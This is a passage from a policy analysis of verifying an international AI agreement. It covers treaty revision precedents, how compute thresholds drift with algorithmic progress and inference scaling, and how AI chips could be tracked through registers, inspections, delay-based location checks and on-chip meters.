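The convention's amendment rules apply only after entry into force, so the negotiators wrote a separate agreement, which prevails wherever it conflicts with Part XI. It cancelled the production limits and compulsory technology transfer, and it required the international mining company to begin with joint ventures. States could apply it provisionally from the day the convention took effect. A state that had already ratified the convention could accept the agreement without ratifying again, by signing it and not objecting within a year of its adoption.

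Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the agreement, a rewrite designed largely to meet its objections, but has still not ratified the convention.

### What made revision easy or hard

None of these cases clearly shows a long wait ruining a good design. Seabed mining comes closest, because economic conditions changed a lot before the rules applied, but the main objections dated from 1982. Film became outdated mostly after entry into force, and the chemical lists had a gap from the beginning. Delay did direct harm to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty by holding back the Soviet yield data, but only because the protocol had tied the data's release to ratification.

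Before a treaty enters into force, the governments concerned can negotiate a new agreement rather than rely on the treaty's amendment rules, as they did for the threshold treaty and seabed mining. The test ban's signatories could try this too, but they include almost every country, whereas the threshold treaty needed the consent of only two governments.

It also helps to give a technical body the power to update details, provided it has this power before entry into force. The Open Skies commission could update the details for sensors only afterwards. Such a power can also go unused. The Open Skies sensor group stopped meeting for years, and nobody proposed adding Novichok to the chemical lists until after an attack. Expiry dates may be a partial remedy. The sensor group had to deal with the technical decisions due to lapse at the end of 2005. However, a decision could expire before members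 agreed on a replacement, and Spitzer reports that this later happened with infrared sensors. The decision on certifying the older scanners was no longer in force in 2019, and Germany could not certify its modern heat camera until the members agreed on a new procedure.

Deadlines also seem to have helped. The negotiators of the seabed agreement and the chemical weapons inspectors both worked towards a known date, which the test ban's secretariat does not have.

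Six treaties are far too few to show how quickly verification designs usually age. They also can't be used to separate the effects of a long wait from those of political conflict, because disputes over a treaty tend to delay it and make it harder to revise. All but one of the six eventually entered into force, so the sample leaves out most failures. For example, NATO states never ratified a 1999 agreement updating the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, so the updated verification rules were never fully tested.

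It is also hard to judge from these cases how the speed of technical change affects verification. Aerial photography took a decade or more to move from film to digital cameras, so the Open Skies commission could spend about five years on new standards and still approve cameras that were on the market. At that pace, it would have failed if the cameras had changed completely every year.

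## How fast compute thresholds go out of date

A compute threshold does not wear out, but it goes out of date as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Common estimates of algorithmic progress imply that the threshold would be ten times too high after one or two years.

### Why rules use training compute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather limit abilities than compute, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Its training compute, by contrast, is a simple product:

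$$\text{training compute} = N \times s \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ the operations each chip can perform per second, $u$ the share of that speed the developer achieves, and $t$ the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a common chip in AI data centres, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

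*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) notes that compute also correlates with a model's ability and risk, and that outsiders can check it. A threshold also spares small developers, who cannot afford enough compute to reach it.

The total still depends on what a regulator decides to count. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Casper and colleagues would add the teacher's training compute to the total, because some of the new model's ability comes from the teacher. Draft guidelines from the European Commission do the same, but those of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, allow developers to leave it out. A distilled model could therefore be above a threshold under the Commission's guidelines but below it under the Forum's.

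### The current thresholds and who may change them

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | Who may change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risk | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties to report serious incidents and, for large developers, to publish safety plans | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Similar duties | State legislature |
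| Draft agreement of Scher and colleagues | 10²² | International approval and monitoring | Director-General for 30 days, then the Executive Council |
| Same draft | 10²⁴ | Ban | Same |

The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that does not need the full legislative process. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says the Act has no automatic formula for adjusting the threshold, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The Commission had apparently not changed the threshold by September 2026, when *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

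Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions. Neither California nor New York appears to have revised its compute threshold since adopting it.

The draft agreement has the fastest procedure. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General of its technical body could change a threshold immediately, whereas even an uncontested technical change to the test ban treaty would take about six months. The Director-General's change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it by consensus. The Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could block a lasting change.

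A US executive order of October 2023 also set a threshold, requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before algorithmic progress had much time to undermine the threshold.

Experts disagree widely about where a treaty should set its compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the outright bans in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) have thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe their own numbers as best guesses.

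### Calculating the drift

Suppose that a certain dangerous ability requires $C_0$ FLOP of training compute today, and that algorithmic progress divides this requirement by a factor $g$ every year. After $t$ years the requirement is $C_0/g^t$. To keep catching the same ability, a threshold that starts at $T_0$ has to fall at the same rate:

$$T(t) = \frac{T_0}{g^t}$$

The table applies this to three published values of $g$ and a wait of 4.3 years, the time the Chemical Weapons Convention took to enter into force.

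| Annual factor $g$ | Time until the threshold is ten times too high | Drift in 4.3 years | What a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | About 110-fold | 9 × 10²¹ |
| 6 | 1.3 years | About 2,200-fold | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| 60 | 7 months | About 4 × 10⁷-fold | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

Even at the slowest of these rates, $g = 3$, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model after 4.3 years with slightly less than 10²² FLOP. The draft agreement requires no approval or monitoring for runs that small, although it would make the 10²⁴ FLOP model illegal to train today.

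A threshold can remain useful for some time if it starts well below the dangerous level. If the dangerous level is $m$ times the threshold at the start, the margin lasts for

$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

years. With a thousandfold margin, this gives 6.3 years at $g = 3$, 3.9 years at $g = 6$ and 1.7 years at $g = 60$. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly to leave such a buffer. But they also say that nobody knows how much training produces a particularly dangerous model, so nobody knows how large the margin is. The thousandfold range among the proposed bans is equivalent to more than six years of drift at $g = 3$.

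### Where the estimates come from

The factor of three comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which compared hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that methods from 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute than methods from 2012 to reach the same performance.

The factor of six comes from a newer study by a team from the research institute Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, which also paid for it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used models' scores on tests of ability. Most tests saturate too quickly to show progress over many years. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. Then they assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ as follows:

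$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The parameter $k$ measures how much capability rises with compute, and $b$ measures the quality of the methods. To estimate $k$, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which contains models of different sizes made with the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

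$$g = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

This result is very uncertain. Because $k$ is in the exponent, a small error in it makes a large difference to $g$. Each Llama generation contributed only four models. The first two generations gave values of about 5 and 4 for $g$, but the third gave about 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third value but found no strong reason to exclude it. The full range runs from 1, which would mean that thresholds do not drift at all, to 50.

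The factor of 60 deserves less weight because it is the top of a range that Barnett cites from earlier work without explaining how it was calculated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions an estimate of 6 but uses 3 in its own projection to be conservative. A low value is cautious when forecasting how powerful AI will become, but it is optimistic when designing a threshold because it makes the threshold seem to last longer.

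The estimates differ partly because they use different measures. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text. Test scores also reflect later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to reason through problems. Test scores should therefore show more progress if those stages have improved faster than earlier ones.

### Why extrapolating is unsafe

Some of the measured progress may not be available to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed without them. Together, the improvements they tested made the model only about eight times more efficient than an older design, the LSTM.

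They attribute most of the remaining gain to two changes that help large models more than small ones. The first was replacing the LSTM with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the large models of 2023, they estimate that it needed about 350 times less. The second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

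By this account, methods improved by a factor of about 2.1 a year for the largest models, compared with about 2.8 in the 2024 study. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may have been only 20-fold. A threshold might go out of date more slowly than the formula suggests, because developers who stay below it use less compute and so benefit less from new methods.

This is only slightly reassuring. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and the figures for large models are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues also considered only methods from before 2024. They cite an estimate that reasoning models, which came later, brought gains equivalent to another tenfold increase in training compute.

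Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth of average progress. After another invention like that, a threshold that had looked sound for years could go out of date within months. The people responsible for it would have little warning if they relied on a long-run average.

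An average rate of progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a newer type of transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. Its efficiency advantage over the older LSTM grows by about 63% a year as developers build larger models, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold. A high rate of progress since 2012 therefore does not guarantee further improvement on the models of 2026.

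The fastest estimate, $g = 60$, might hold for a short period, but it is very hard to believe for four years in a row. After 4.3 years at that rate, training a model equivalent to today's 10²⁴ FLOP model would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in less than a minute.

Progress could still speed up. If Ho and colleagues had made a forecast in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, it would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. Ho and colleagues also say that AI systems might speed up progress by doing some of the research. For planning a year or two ahead, a factor of 3 to 6 seems reasonable, with some extra margin for a jump. For longer periods, the formula is mainly useful for showing how large the error could become.

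### More models above a fixed line

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in the opposite way. As developers spend more on training, a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models will include more and more ordinary ones. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

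To get these numbers, they projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that developers would spend 30% to 40% of it on training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. Their data include only notable models, so the median counts are probably too low. But no single law would apply to all of these models, since some developers will not offer theirs in the EU or the United States.

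One way to keep a compute threshold from going out of date is to define it relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028 to fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, which would keep a regulator's workload manageable.

A relative threshold, however, would move in the wrong direction for a treaty meant to prevent a fixed level of danger. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, the threshold would rise about 1,000-fold in 4.3 years. At $g = 3$, the compute needed for a given dangerous ability would fall 110-fold in the same period. The ratio of the threshold to the compute needed would therefore grow more than 100,000-fold.

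Whether a threshold should go up or down therefore depends on its purpose. The EU's AI Act targets abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so it makes sense to raise its threshold as those models improve. A treaty meant to stop anyone from building a model with a particular ability has to lower its threshold as training methods become more efficient. An unchanged threshold can miss a dangerous model trained with efficient methods and still cover an ordinary one trained without them.

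Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023 in Kumar and Manning's data, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which puts it above the EU's threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about a tenth as much and falls below the threshold, although Scher and colleagues considered it close to the frontier in late 2025.

### Limits on supercomputer exports

The US government had a similar problem with its export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s it rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer rated above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian customer in countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary business computers were soon approaching that level. The government raised the limit several times, and it reached 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later.

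That was a 27-fold increase in about six years, or roughly 1.7-fold a year. That rate is slower than any of the three drift rates in the table, but it still required repeated revisions. A 1997 law made revising harder by allowing some increases to take effect only 180 days after the president reported them to Congress, long enough for the new limit to start looking outdated as well. In 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days.

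By 2006 the measure itself was no longer suitable, because buyers could build a powerful machine by linking many ordinary processors. The Commerce Department replaced it with "adjusted peak performance", which weights processors by type.

The US controls on AI chips needed a similar change after a year. The first version, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by designing chips with slower connections for the Chinese market. In October 2023 the government dropped the test for connection speed and added one for a chip's performance relative to its size.

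The United States could make all these changes without asking the countries it was restricting, but the parties to an AI agreement would have to agree on each change with their rivals. Revising the threshold might also not be enough if training compute had become a poor measure of what a model can do.

### Inference scaling

Training compute is a poorer measure of a model's ability if that ability can increase after training. A developer can often get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. This method, called inference scaling, uses extra compute each time someone runs the model.

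Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb. Multiplying the compute used for inference by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying training compute by $10^{0.7}$, or about five. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with

$$10^{24 + 0.7 \times 4} = 10^{26.8} \text{ FLOP}$$

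This is above the EU, California and New York thresholds, although the training run was below all of them. The run would be just within the draft agreement's legal limit.

Ord notes, however, that many techniques for inference scaling stop helping beyond a certain point. Developers have steadily raised that point, and OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Inference scaling also reduces how many copies of a model can run at once. If every answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Inference scaling helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming.

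These limits make widespread use less likely, but someone could still use a very large amount of inference compute on a few important tasks. Finding weaknesses in software, for example, is a programming problem whose results an attacker can check.

When Ord wrote, larger training runs were reportedly bringing only modest gains. The *International AI Safety Report*'s estimate of fivefold annual growth suggests that developers still find large training runs worthwhile. Training compute therefore remains informative, but it is no longer enough to show what a model can do.

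Some inference happens during training, for example when a model generates data for its successor. A regulator could include this compute in the total, as Casper and colleagues recommend for work on training data in general. Inference after training is harder to include, because the total would then depend on how each user runs the model. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

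### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds reply that regulators can use them to choose which models to test, and that thresholds were never supposed to identify dangerous models on their own. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari accepts this use of thresholds and calls them necessary but not sufficient.

This works well for ordinary models above the threshold. If testing shows that a model is harmless, its developer has lost some time and money, and the regulator can move on to the next one. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody would test them. A first filter therefore needs a low threshold, and regulators need enough staff to examine all the harmless models it catches.

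A treaty also has fewer fallback options than a domestic law. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring or controlling inference and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but that none was adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself. A regulator can require a company to cooperate, while treaty inspectors may face a government that wants to deceive them.

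### Keeping the number up to date

Updating thresholds regularly would solve much of the problem. Casper and colleagues suggest doing so every three or six months. With six months between updates, a threshold would drift by a factor of about 1.7 at $g = 3$ and 2.4 at $g = 6$, which a modest safety margin could cover.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that an expert panel use broad tests of ability to help set the new threshold. If a new model matched the best earlier one with a third of the compute, for example, the panel could cut the threshold to a third. The paper recommends a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise. The panel would also need to know how much compute each model took. Many developers do not publish this, and a treaty cannot oblige them to until it is in force.

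Lowering the threshold also has practical drawbacks. It brings more training runs under the rules and makes smaller clusters of chips worth monitoring. At some point the rules would cover research that governments want to allow.

The alternative is to slow the algorithmic progress that makes thresholds go out of date, which is the purpose of the draft agreement's restrictions on research. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and monitoring them would help the technical body notice any progress that continued despite the restrictions. Gundlach and colleagues think the limit on compute could also slow progress, because some improvements are hard to discover without large training runs.

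Both effects would begin only at entry into force. At $g = 3$, a hundredfold safety margin would run out in 4.2 years, so a treaty that took as long to enter into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention would have no margin left by then. After that, restrictions on research could prevent further drift, but developers would still know the methods they had already learned.

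## How long chip-tracking methods stay usable

Inspectors can enforce a compute threshold only if they know where the AI chips are. Four methods could help: sales and shipping registers, inspections of data centres, location checks based on signal delay, and usage meters built into the chips. The first three would probably stay usable for several generations of chips with modest changes, while meters are still years away. The bigger problem is that a method introduced late misses many of the chips already sold.

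### Sales and shipping registers

A chip registry gives every chip an identifier, such as a serial number, and records who holds it and where. The manufacturer makes the first entry, and later owners report when they sell, move or scrap the chip. Manufacturers have their own sales records, but a global registry like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose does not appear to exist.

New chip models hardly affect a register, since they only require new entries. Its coverage does depend on how many companies make the chips. As of 2023, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A register that started at TSMC's factories would therefore have included most advanced chips.

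The entries can still be wrong. CSIS cites an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, a register would have named the wrong owner from the start. Resale is another weak point. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Nvidia calls the known diversion insignificant.

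Changing a register takes new reporting rules and software but no new hardware. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long this would take internationally. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on tracking exported chips, would give the government a year to write its own rules.

### Inspections of data centres

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and compare them with the register. This works for any generation of chip. International inspections of AI chips are only a proposal, but manufacturers already do such checks on a small scale. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites to check that its products are still where they are allowed to be.

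Inspectors also need to know which buildings to visit. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre and that electricity use roughly indicates how much computing goes on inside. But inspectors cannot tell AI training from, say, climate modelling by electricity use alone, and no published study shows how often this method would raise false alarms. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would be easy to miss in a large industrial facility.

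Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but progress in AI could make them less trustworthy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that a data centre's operator could stage the scene or use AI to generate a fake video feed. This would be target change, because the camera would still work but its footage would no longer be reliable evidence.

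Changing how inspectors work requires training them and agreeing on the rules, and the agreement may take longer. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the US bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which would not have to be random or at short notice. An operator who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. A government can correct such a mistake in its own regulations fairly quickly, but the mistake could last much longer in a treaty, since the inspection rules are among the hardest parts of the test ban treaty to amend.

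### Location checks by signal delay

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a digital signature that proves its identity. If the reply takes $\Delta t$ seconds to come back, the chip's distance $d$ from the server can be at most

$$d \leq \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in Beijing, which is more than 4,000 kilometres away.

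A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. The check can confirm that a chip is near the server but not that it has left. IAPS suggests using delay checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. A chip in a warehouse cannot reply, so the method reveals little until somebody installs it. Satellite positioning would not help much, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, because the signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

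Delay checks have already worked in a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips. In December 2025, Nvidia also introduced a commercial product, Fleet Intelligence, mainly to help customers manage their data centres. According to *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, on the Vietnamese site CafeF, each of Nvidia's data-centre chips carries a digital certificate from the factory. Fleet Intelligence collects measurements such as power use, temperature and network delay, and the chip's certificate lets Nvidia check that they are genuine.

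On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. By Barnett's figures, a single frontier training run can use that many. Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia also does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

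This method depends more on the chip than a register does. The chip needs a secure identity, and its owner has to run the software and keep the chip connected. Updating the software should be fairly quick and cheap. Nvidia took about a year to go from introducing Fleet Intelligence to requiring it from some customers. An earlier proposal, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

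Repairing the chip's identity could be much harder. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access might extract the secret key behind the signature. It proposes identifying chips by small physical differences instead, and this method recognized up to 100% of chips in small tests. The method would need much larger trials before a treaty could rely on it.

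### US chip-location law in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

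The semiconductor industry's main US association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, but never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's later decision to require its own software supports Foster's account.

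The final text was not yet public, but Eastland's sources say it changed little in the negotiations. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House in June, is the fullest guide to its wording. The amendment lets the Commerce Department choose among inspections, sworn statements by reliable companies, and delay checks. It also allows the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the cost to the government at about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, excluding what companies would spend.

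Huizenga's wording limits the first rule, due within a year, to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. The department must review the methods within two years of that day and then once a year for three more years. After each review, it has up to two years to require better methods. If the act became law in December 2026, improvements from the first review might not be compulsory until December 2030. This is still much faster than the test ban treaty, whose first review was to come ten years after entry into force.

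The act would cover only part of what an AI agreement needs. It exempts chips inside the United States, and it does not authorize the government to require physical changes to chips for location checks. It also has no effect on chips that China makes for itself. An agreement between the two countries would therefore need new arrangements for many of the most important chips.

The act also wouldn't show what anyone uses the chips for. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The stricter bill would require a licence to run advanced chips, and each chip would have to check its licence before running.

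### Meters built into chips

A usage meter counts the operations a chip performs so that inspectors can compare the total with what its owner declared. Ansari describes three designs.

The cheapest option would adapt counters that Nvidia's H100 chip already contains. Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to deceive inspectors. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Nobody has yet established how much this would slow the chip down.

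The remaining design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which stops working when its usage allowance runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors:

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^9} = 0.005$$

Development time is therefore a bigger obstacle to on-chip metering than space on the chip. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes, and an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology. It would take another four years to become common enough. The total, five and a half to eight years, is longer than the Chemical Weapons Convention took to enter into force. A delay in ratification would not make these meters outdated, and might give engineers time to finish them.

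Changing a meter later could also be slow. Manufacturers would have to build it into every new chip design, and a hardware flaw might stay in the chips until their owners replaced them.

Until meters exist, cloud companies' records are the best substitute. They already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they leave out organizations that own their chips. Software trained on data from computing clusters has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work.

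### How fast new chips replace old ones

A mechanism that works only on new chips becomes useful faster if the world's computing power is growing quickly. Suppose installed AI computing power is $S$ today and grows by a factor $k$ every year, and that all new chips carry the mechanism from now on. After $t$ years the total is $Sk^t$. Today's chips can supply at most $S$ of it, so their share is at most

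$$\frac{S}{Sk^t} = \frac{1}{k^t}$$

The true share would be lower, because some of today's chips will have failed or gone out of use.

Kumar and Manning expected the compute available for AI to grow about fourfold a year, which suggests $k = 4$. They made this forecast in 2025 without counting installed chips, so the table also shows slower growth.

| Years after all new chips carry the mechanism | Older chips' share at $k = 2$ | At $k = 3$ | At $k = 4$ |
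|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 11% | 6% |
| 4.3 | 5% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

At any of these rates, older chips would supply only a small part of the world's computing power by the time a treaty as slow as the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. They would make up a larger share of the total number of chips, because each old chip is slower than a new one.

The calculation starts when all new chips have the mechanism, which could be years away for meters. If total computing power grew fourfold a year and meters took 18 months to develop, chips without meters would have eight times today's computing power before the first metered chip left the factory. If development took four years, they would have 256 times as much, although growth might well slow before then.

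It is also unrealistic to assume that every new chip will be tracked. If a fraction $u$ of new computing power escapes tracking, the untracked share after $t$ years is at most

$$\frac{1}{k^t} + u\left(1 - \frac{1}{k^t}\right)$$

which levels off at $u$ instead of falling to zero. With $k = 4$ and $u$ = 5%, the untracked share after 4.3 years would be about 5%. But total computing power would have grown almost 390-fold, so the untracked part would be about 20 times as large as all the computing power installed today. A register that is 95% complete could look like a success and still miss a great deal.

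### Why the number of untracked chips matters

Even if every new chip were tracked, older untracked chips would still exist. Barnett points out that a large enough number of untracked chips could undermine limits on AI, however small their share of all chips. One thousand H100s running at half speed perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, in about 12 days.

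Algorithmic progress makes these chips more dangerous each year, even as their share of the world's computing power falls. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. The thousand chips would need about 32 years, and most would fail long before then. If better methods cut the compute required threefold a year, the same chips could train an equivalent model in one year after about 3.1 years of progress, or after 1.9 years if the cut were sixfold. These figures are rough, because the chips might have too little memory or connections that are too slow.

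### Training spread over many sites

Chips in a training run normally exchange results constantly, so developers put them close together and link them with very fast connections. In distributed training, the chips don't need to communicate as often, so they can be far apart.

This could require tracking clusters that would be harmless on their own. Suppose an agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because even a 16-chip cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If 100 clusters of that size worked together without losing speed, they would need about a week. Even if slow connections cut their speed to a tenth, they would finish in about ten weeks.

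Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but they would have many more sites to inspect. Barnett suggests that limiting the memory of each unmonitored cluster might be enough. Internet providers could also look for the data traffic that distributed training produces, although a skilled developer might be able to disguise it. The software that recognizes AI training would help less here. Ansari reports that it becomes less accurate when a developer spreads the work over several cloud companies.

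The Remote Access Security Act, a bill on renting chips to Chinese firms, would also depend on cluster size. Schneider, Patel and Nanos explain in *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?* that it would cover only clusters that serve a single customer and are large enough for frontier training. The Commerce Department would set the minimum size. If distributed training improved, the department would have to keep lowering that minimum or find a way to add up one customer's clusters at different companies.

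Distributed training affects some tracking methods more than others. A register of individual chips would stay accurate even if owners spread the chips over a hundred buildings, as long as they reported the moves. It would weaken inspections most, because each visit would cover fewer chips.

### More chip makers

Chip tracking also becomes harder if more companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors would have more factories to watch, and every manufacturer would need its own secure identities and location software. A rule that applied only to Nvidia's chips would miss equally powerful ones from Huawei. States would therefore have to define tracked chips by their capabilities and update that definition as chips improved.

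Another US bill, the Match Act, would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Its supporters argue that this would make it harder for China to develop rivals to Nvidia's chips (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). If the supporters are right, chip production would stay concentrated for longer. But if China depended less on American chips, it might have less reason to accept American tracking, so the bill's effect on a future agreement is hard to predict.

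Competition could also weaken tracking of American chips. Huizenga's wording requires the Commerce Department to compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year. The department could waive the tracking rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and enough foreign chips not covered by the rules were available. The United States might therefore stop tracking its own exports as untracked foreign chips spread.

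### Will tracking last, or is it already too late?

Chip tracking may go out of date slowly because advanced chips are so hard to make. Barnett notes that only a few suppliers make the high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines that chip factories need. New ways of manufacturing semiconductors have taken decades to mature. Building a rival to TSMC would take much longer than publishing a better training method, which can be done in a day, and inspectors could see the new factories.

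This is a good reason to expect tracking of new chips to work for years, perhaps longer than any fixed compute threshold. It gives less assurance about who will control the factories. If China could make enough advanced chips of its own, two rival states would each have to let the other watch its production, even if the world still had only a few factories.

The opposing view is that the loss of control may already be under way. Barnett thinks new production is much easier to track than chips already sold are to find, and that the wide spread of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible. Chips hidden by a government in a few secret facilities would be easier to recover if that government later cooperated. Even so, Barnett rates the loss of chip tracking as difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible.

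Both views are plausible because they are mostly about different chips. Slow change in the industry helps with tracking new chips, but whether tracking works for old ones depends on how many are already unaccounted for, and there appears to be no reliable public count. Ansari adds that developing meters may take about as long as production stays concentrated, so the meters could arrive too late to benefit from that concentration.

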